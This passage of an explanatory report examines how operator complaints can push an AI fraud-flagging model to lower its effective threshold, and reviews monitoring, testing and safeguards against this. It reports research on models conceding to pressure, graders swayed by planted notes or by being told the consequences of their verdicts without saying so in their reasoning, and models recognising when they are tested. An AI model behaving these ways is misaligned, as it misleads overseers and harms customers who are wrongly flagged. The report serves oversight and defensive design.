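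The method needs large effects or large samples. In a test with 160 questions, it correctly detected that a model made more mistakes on questions that required a longer chain of lookups. But in simulations of similar size, it confirmed fewer than 10% of real differences of 5 to 15 points. It also reported false patterns more often than a standard statistical correction did. An audit of a few hundred claims that finds no pattern is therefore weak evidence that the false alarms are evenly spread.

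### Graders who can see the complaint

Ordinary software can compare the list of flagged claims with the known answers. The insurer may need a person or another model to judge the explanations, such as whether the fraud model admitted that the names it added were weak cases. If that grader can see the complaint, the complaint may affect its judgement too.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four grading models tools to check whether another AI system had completed a task, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the graders' correct verdicts. When two Claude models deferred to the expert, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion first. The note made graders reject good work more often than accept bad work, so telling a grader that "this model tends to over-flag"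 could lead it to report over-flagging that isn't there.

Information about consequences can have a similar effect. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told graders what would happen to a model after their verdicts. One grader's detection of subtly harmful answers fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to the model's release. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in the grader's written reasoning, so reading it wouldn't have exposed the bias.

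Kaplan points out that a grader's fixed bias cancels out when the same grader assesses a model before and after a change. But if the grader is harsher whenever it sees a complaint from the operator, its bias differs between the conditions and doesn't cancel out. The tester should therefore remove the operator's message and shuffle the replies before grading them.

### Models that recognise a test

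The fraud model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did best. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

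Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were in a test tended to behave more safely, but also one in which adding or removing such remarks barely changed open models' answers. Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. Still, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because it so often said it was being tested.

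Real claims in their usual format are harder for the model to recognise as a test than invented ones. The insurer can also plant known cases in the live queue, with new names and dates, and remove them before an investigator contacts anyone. If the model flags weak claims more readily in the live queue than in the formal test, the test may not reflect how the model behaves in use.

### Monitoring the live system

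A test before launch can't catch later changes. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and an operator's complaints can accumulate in stored memory. The insurer should therefore rerun the same claims regularly with the live system's current instructions and memory, because a copy of the model without them would not show changes they caused.

Kaplan recommends first comparing two runs of an unchanged model, which should show no difference. The insurer can then lower the threshold by a known amount to see whether its monitoring detects the change.

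Testers should also investigate a random sample of all unflagged claims to estimate how much fraud the model is missing. Banks sample cases just below the cut-off, which Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* calls "below-the-line" testing, but this leaves out lower-scoring cases. *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, a rulebook from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, calls for testers with an appropriate level of independence. A team with a quota for referrals should not decide whether the threshold has fallen.

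The insurer also has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. One common method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of departures from the normal level, so small changes in the same direction add up. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, tried a range of alarm settings on simulated changes, and in seven runs no setting detected the change. It recommends no default, because the right setting depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. The insurer might allow one a year and set the alarm limit using data from a period when nothing had changed.

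### Three reasons why flags might double

An increase in live flags doesn't by itself show that a threshold has fallen. In the example of 10,000 claims, the model with a threshold of 2.0 flags 275, of which 50 are frauds. The table shows three changes that would each raise the number of flags to 550.

| | Before | Threshold falls to 1.65 | Fraud rises from 1% to 6.8% | All live scores rise by 0.35 |
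|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 275 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
| Frauds among the flags | 50 | 64 | 338 | 64 |
| Precision | 18% | 12% | 61% | 12% |
| Hit rate on the frozen claims | 50% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate on the frozen claims | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Frauds expected in 500 unflagged claims | 3 | 2 | 18 | 2 |

When the threshold falls, the model flags more of the frozen claims and live precision drops. An increase in fraud would instead raise precision and leave the frozen results unchanged. Fraud would have to increase almost sevenfold to double the flags, so a small rise in fraud probably doesn't explain a doubling.

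*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls the second change label shift, meaning that the share of true cases changes but true and false cases each look the same as before. Testing for it directly requires verified outcomes, which are scarce after launch. Verifying fraud may take months, but the insurer can rerun the frozen claims the same day. Checking the random sample of unflagged claims takes longer than the rerun but helps confirm the cause, because 18 frauds in 500 is far more than the usual three.

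The third change comes from the data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit, an Israeli health service that uses a model to predict which patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, monitoring detected a shift in the results of a blood test, which investigators traced to a testing kit introduced that March. The test had little influence on the model's predictions, but a similar change in a more influential measurement could have raised many patients' scores.

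A redesigned claim form could have the same effect for the insurer. The model would flag more live claims with less precision, as it would with a lower threshold, but the frozen claims would give their old results because they still use the old form. If staff entered known cases through the new form, the model would flag more of those too, and the insurer would know to examine the form before blaming the model or the people who complained to it.

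## Which safeguards keep a threshold in place, and what do they cost?

An insurer whose fraud model starts flagging weak claims after operators complain can rewrite the model's instructions, choose a model with different training, or set the cut-off outside the model. It can also have someone check the flags, control who may alter the system, and change what staff earn for using it. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from tests in which a user disputed an answer or a researcher wanted a particular result. Of the measures below, only written rules have been tested with an operator who kept asking for more output.

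### Telling a model to change only on evidence

The easiest safeguard to add is a paragraph in the system prompt. In their exam-question study, Basta and colleagues used one that instructed the model to treat insistence, claimed expertise and reports that others agree as reasons to re-check an answer, but not to change it. If the user offered an argument or a fact, the model had to rework the problem and change its answer only if the argument held up. If the user gave no reason, the model had to request one.

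When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B conceded to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which the model accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. If users were right half the time, the instruction would raise the share of conversations ending with the correct answer from about 51% to 64%. If users were right 70% of the time, it would lower that share from 70% to 53%. It would make no difference if users were right just under 60% of the time.

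GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to concede, and its bias (c) rose by 0.82 under claimed authority. Its sensitivity (d'), or ability to judge when to concede, did not improve under any kind of pressure. Ministral 3B hardly changed how often it conceded. Only Llama's sensitivity improved, partly because it had previously conceded to almost everyone. A one-line warning not to simply agree with the user worked about as well for Llama, except when users cited a source.

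The experiment probably overstates how many corrections would be lost. The simulated users never gave an argument, even when they were right, and they ignored the model's questions about their reasoning. A fraud analyst, by contrast, might give the model a fact to consider, such as that a garage does not exist. A complaint that the list is too short contains no argument, like the simulated users' objections, so a model that followed the instruction would reread the claims and ask what the analyst thinks it missed. Nobody in the study made that kind of complaint.

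### Training a model to resist pressure and still follow evidence

If a developer rewards a model only for resisting pressure, the model may learn to ignore evidence too. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Pressure, What Pressure?* by splitting the reward into parts, an approach they call reward decomposition.

One experiment used 800 question sets, each with two passages of evidence that pointed to opposite answers. The model first answered with each passage and no pressure. Then a user claimed authority, at three strengths, and always asserted the same opinion, which one passage supported and the other contradicted. A model that defers to the user agrees in both cases, and a model that ignores evidence gives the same answer regardless of the passage. Only a model that reads the passage and disregards the user's status gets both right.

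The total reward for a factual question is

R = γR_p + βR_c + εR_pos + αR_q − δR_g

where the Greek letters are fixed weights. A separate language model compares the new answer with the pressure-free answer to the same passage. R_p is high when the two don't contradict each other, and R_c is high when the new answer follows from the old one. R_pos applies only when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards a clear commitment to what the evidence supports. R_q anchors answers in mathematics and physics, where they can be verified. R_g is a penalty for hedging or for repeating the user's opinion. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

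Removing one part of the reward at a time showed that the parts have different effects. Without R_p, the trained Llama 3.1 model's drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while its fidelity to the evidence barely changed. Without R_c, fidelity fell by half and drift rose only slightly. These measures rely on the same kind of comparison as the reward, so a test with different prompts is better evidence. On one such test, where the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the training reduced sycophancy by about 16 or 17 percentage points in five small open models. Llama 3.1 fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so it still followed the suggestion more than half the time. Sycophancy did not improve in cases where avoiding it requires a model to challenge a user's premise or moral framing.

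Another drawback is that the method treats the model's answer without pressure as the standard, so a model that misses half of all frauds when nobody complains would learn to keep missing them when somebody does. Mohsin and colleagues did not count how many valid corrections from users the trained models rejected. Their published training data used claims of authority, not requests for more findings. A developer could adapt the method to flagging by giving the model the same cases with and without a complaint and rewarding it for flagging the same ones, then adding real evidence and rewarding it for changing its list.

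An operator who buys a model can't see the reward it was trained on and has to rely on what the developer discloses. One such disclosure is the release testing for sycophancy that OpenAI promised after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. But those tests were a response to flattery, and a model could pass a flattery test while still filling a list that should be empty with items that fall below the threshold.

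### Keeping the cut-off outside the model

Models that gave in to pressure on exam questions still refused unverified customers when a system message specified which customers were verified. Claude Code often left its own decision rule out of its conclusions. Both results support having ordinary software apply the rule.

In such a design, the model scores each claim in a separate query that contains the claim file and none of the conversation. Software compares the score with a cut-off that the insurer stores in a settings file. The model that talks to the analyst receives the finished list and can explain it but not add to it. A complaint therefore cannot affect the scores or the cut-off. If the insurer only hid the cut-off from the model, a complaint could still inflate the scores.

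Anyone with permission can still lower the threshold in the file, so the software should log each change with the old and new values, the date, the person responsible and the reason. Readers could then check a reason such as "the cost of a missed fraud has doubled", and if the reason was "the investigators need work", there would at least be a record of operator demand. Journalists could trace the British police forces' reversal on face matching because officials had documented it.

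The separation makes corrections slower. If the analyst types that a garage does not exist, the scoring model can't use that fact until somebody adds it to the file. Automatic forwarding would save time, but the software would need to distinguish facts from complaints, and an analyst could disguise a complaint as a fact by writing that "everyone here is sure about claim 14". A fixed cut-off also goes out of date. If the cost of a miss rises, the old cut-off will miss cases it should now catch.

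Voroshilov's simulated asset manager provides the only direct evidence about demand. Under repeated complaints, the agent emailed ineligible contacts much less often when its instructions stated the eligibility rules, which supports writing rules down. Because the agent applied the rules itself, it is unknown how much more an external check would have helped, though software that blocked ineligible addresses would have stopped those emails.

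The analyst who complains about an empty list still deserves a useful answer. The system could reply:

> None of the 400 claims reaches the 10% cut-off, so none is a referral. The nearest are claim 212 (7%), claim 87 (6%) and claim 341 (4%). Claim 212 ranks highest because the customer bought the policy five weeks before the accident. If you know something about a claim that is missing from its file, you can add it and the system will score that claim again. The head of fraud can change the cut-off if the cost of a missed fraud has changed.

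The reply gives the analyst the strongest cases without flagging them, and offers separate ways to raise new evidence and new costs. It could still lead to wasted work. When a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, opening claim 212 wastes 0.93 units on average and saves only 0.63. An analyst with a quota may open all three claims anyway, and staff may gradually come to treat "the nearest three" as the list of flagged claims. The insurer can watch for this by counting how often staff open claims below the cut-off. Because a made-up 7% is worse than no number, the insurer also needs to check the percentages against real outcomes.

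### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

An operator who can't move the cut-off can reword the scoring prompt until more claims pass. Researchers who use language models to label data can do the same thing. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to stop them in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher chooses the prompt, settings and analysis using current models, publishes them with a list of eligible model families, and then runs the study on the first eligible model that appears afterwards. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when the plan is published.

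The team tested the idea on two questions with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should be the right answer about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the later day at least 53% of the time. The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). When the team preregistered its own experiment, 6 of 7 hacks failed on the next model.

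The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would score at least 53% about 31% of the time, so a hack that succeeded by luck would fail about 69% of the time when tried again, whether on a new model or an old one. The review result is better evidence, although it is based on 23 cases.

The procedure still seems to pick up real effects. When Thomas and colleagues altered the mix of diaries so that the later day really was lower more often, the next model detected the effect about as often as a rerun of the same model did. The main drawback is delay, since a researcher who preregistered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model.

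An insurer can fix its prompt and cut-off without waiting for a new model, then judge them on claims that arrive later, though it may take months to learn which of those were fraudulent. The procedure suits approving changes to the system rather than handling live claims, which can't wait that long. Thomas and colleagues tested it against prompts chosen to produce a desired result, which is closer to a manager repeatedly adjusting a prompt than to an analyst complaining in the chat.

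### Choosing a cut-off with a statistical guarantee

A manager might accept a cut-off more readily if it came from an agreed limit on errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a method for finding one. The insurer chooses a loss, such as 1 for each honest claim that the model flags and 0 for each that it leaves alone, and a limit α on the average loss. It then scores n past claims with known outcomes. If R(λ) is their average loss at cut-off λ, and B is the largest loss possible, the method picks the smallest λ for which

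[n / (n + 1)] × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next claim is then at most α. The second term is the next claim's contribution to the average if its loss is as large as possible, so the left side is an upper limit on the average loss over all n + 1 claims. The new claim is equally likely to be any of them, so the limit also applies to its expected loss.

Suppose the insurer wants to flag at most 5% of honest claims and has 100 honest claims for calibration. If the model flags k of them, the left side becomes (k + 1)/101.

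| Cut-off | Honest claims flagged, of 100 | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 9.9% |
| 65 | 5 | 5.9% |
| 70 | 3 | 4.0% |
| 75 | 1 | 2.0% |

The method sets the cut-off at 70. A cut-off of 65 flags exactly 5% of the sample, but it leaves no margin in case the rate in a small sample is low by chance.

If no cut-off meets the limit, the method falls back on the most conservative setting, according to the restatement of the rule in *NL2RCtrl* (2026). For this insurer, that would mean flagging nobody, which the procedure allows.

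A cap on false alarms does not limit misses. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the model with a d' of 2 from earlier sections misses about 36% of frauds. The insurer could cap misses instead, a use that *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes for models that assign several labels. But with misses capped at 20%, the model would flag about 12% of honest claims. No cut-off can keep false alarms to 5% and misses to 20%, so meeting both limits would require a better model.

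The guarantee also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. That holds for the share of honest claims flagged, but not for the share of flags that are false, because a higher cut-off can remove a true case and leave a false one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that for such losses the limit rises to α plus a term for how far the sample's results could differ from the true ones across all the settings considered. An insurer can subtract that term from α in advance, but this makes the cut-off stricter.

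Operator demand can violate a different assumption, that the calibration claims and the new claims are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. If the insurer calibrated the model without complaints and a complaint later raises every live score by ten points, a cut-off of 70 flags the claims that 60 would have flagged before, and the false-alarm rate is about 9% instead of 3%. Fraudsters who learn what the model looks for also break exchangeability, as does calibration on claims that investigators opened only because the model had flagged them. An operator who recalibrates on one sample after another and keeps the lowest cut-off also invalidates the guarantee.

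A manager can also get more flags by raising α. At 10%, the cut-off in the example drops to 60. This is the better way because the manager has to state how many honest customers the insurer is willing to investigate. The mathematics holds whatever the operator wants, as long as its assumptions are met, but these papers don't examine a model whose scores respond to complaints.

### Reviewers who try to refute a finding

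A second reviewer can check the model's flags. In Agarwal's search for software defects, some AI agents argued that each candidate was real while others tried to refute it. Many of the refuting agents saw only the claim, not the reasoning behind it, so a persuasive explanation could not sway them. A model from a different developer then reviewed the remaining candidates and removed about five false findings that the agents had passed.

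The reviewers discarded about four in five candidates, but that figure doesn't show whether they chose well. In the 10,000-claim example, a threshold of 1.5 flags 69 frauds and 661 honest claims. If reviewers discarded 79% of both groups, they would discard 55 of the frauds and precision would stay at 9.5%. If they instead discarded 90% of the honest claims and 20% of the frauds, precision would rise to about 45%. Agarwal did not measure how many real defects the process discarded.

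The reviewers nearly discarded at least one real flaw. They unanimously rejected a flaw in an image-colour library because they thought an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. An agent told to look for other ways to trigger it then found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the flaw now has an official vulnerability number. The opposite error occurred with OpenSSL, where more than 80 agents shared a mistaken assumption about how the software handles a failed decryption, and the campaign produced a false finding. A fresh agent disproved it by compiling the program and running three test cases. Agarwal then required a practical test before disclosure.

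A fraud finding can't be tested the way a program can be tested by compiling it, but someone can phone the garage to check. One call may be more useful than ten more opinions from models that have read the same file.

Instructing a reviewer to refute findings also creates pressure, in the opposite direction from a complaint about empty lists. Balani and Panda's harshly critical prompt, for example, led a model to express doubt about a sound result. An insurer that adds such a reviewer should therefore include known frauds among the claims it reviews and keep the analyst's complaint out of its prompt. Agarwal's campaign cost about $250 in subscription fees over 31 days, excluding the researcher's time. It tested whether reviewers could catch false findings, but not while anyone was pressing for a longer list.

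### Change control for medical software and bank models

A regulator can require a developer to submit a plan stating what it will change and how it will check the result. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

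The guidance includes an example close to alert fatigue. According to the consultancy StarFish Medical, it describes a patient monitor whose plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the device's sensitivity (its hit rate) stays within a preset margin. A manufacturer that wanted to reduce alarms because nurses had complained would have to show that the device wasn't missing many more patients. A change outside the plan generally requires a new submission, which takes time and may delay a useful correction.

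The plan covers changes by the manufacturer. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model chose their own alert thresholds, and a manufacturer's plan would not necessarily control such settings. The FDA also labelled the December 2024 edition of the guidance non-binding. The agency has not settled its approach to devices built on generative AI, which includes language models. The FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should evaluate and monitor these devices, and RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments in response.

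In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* for American banks, replacing the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, documenting exceptions, and watching for conflicts of interest between the people who build a model and those who validate it. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. U.S. Bank's staff lacked the influence to remove its alert caps, even though they had evidence that the caps were hiding suspicious activity.

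Under the guidance, questions from business managers are welcome, particularly when a model's results are unexpected. An empty list is an unexpected result, so operators can also use such questions to demand more output. Whether a manager's question leads to a better model or just a lower threshold depends on how strong the challenge is.

Several gaps limit the guidance's protection. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. Its definition of a model leaves out fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, which may exclude some of the rules that raise money-laundering alerts. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that reviews those alerts. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026),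 a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

Validation before use delays improvements as well as mistakes. The guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation when there is an urgent business need, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. A manager who is short of alerts might describe the shortage as an urgent need. Neither regulator's document reports an experiment on whether these procedures reduce errors or withstand pressure for more alerts.

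### Paying for confirmed cases

If staff earn a bonus for every flag, they have a reason to work around all of these controls. Paying only for confirmed cases weakens that reason. Suppose the fraud team bears the cost C_FP of each false alarm and C_FN of each miss, and earns a bonus r for each confirmed fraud. Its best cut-off is

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + r)

The table compares this with a bonus for every flag when a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs nine.

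| Bonus | Cut-off if every flag earns it | Cut-off if only confirmed frauds earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 9.1% |

The confirmed-fraud bonus still lowers the cut-off slightly. The insurer could cancel this effect by charging the team one-ninth of the bonus for each false alarm.

This result holds only if the team bears the cost of false alarms. If C_FP is zero for the team, its best cut-off is zero even when only confirmed frauds earn money, much as it was for people who sent reports to curl's bug bounty. Agarwal notes that HackerOne also paused its Internet Bug Bounty programme in March 2026, after AI had increased submissions beyond what its reviewers could handle. These programmes are the closest thing to a field test of the idea, and they suggest that a reward for true cases needs a charge for false ones. A charge can also lead to missed cases,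 because investigators may stop reporting difficult frauds they aren't sure they can prove.

Confirming fraud can take months, and a team that correctly flags nothing still gets no credit unless the insurer also checks unflagged claims. A small check is weak evidence about a single batch. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 50 will contain no fraud about 60% of the time. The insurer would have to combine samples from many batches before it could reward a team for finding nothing.
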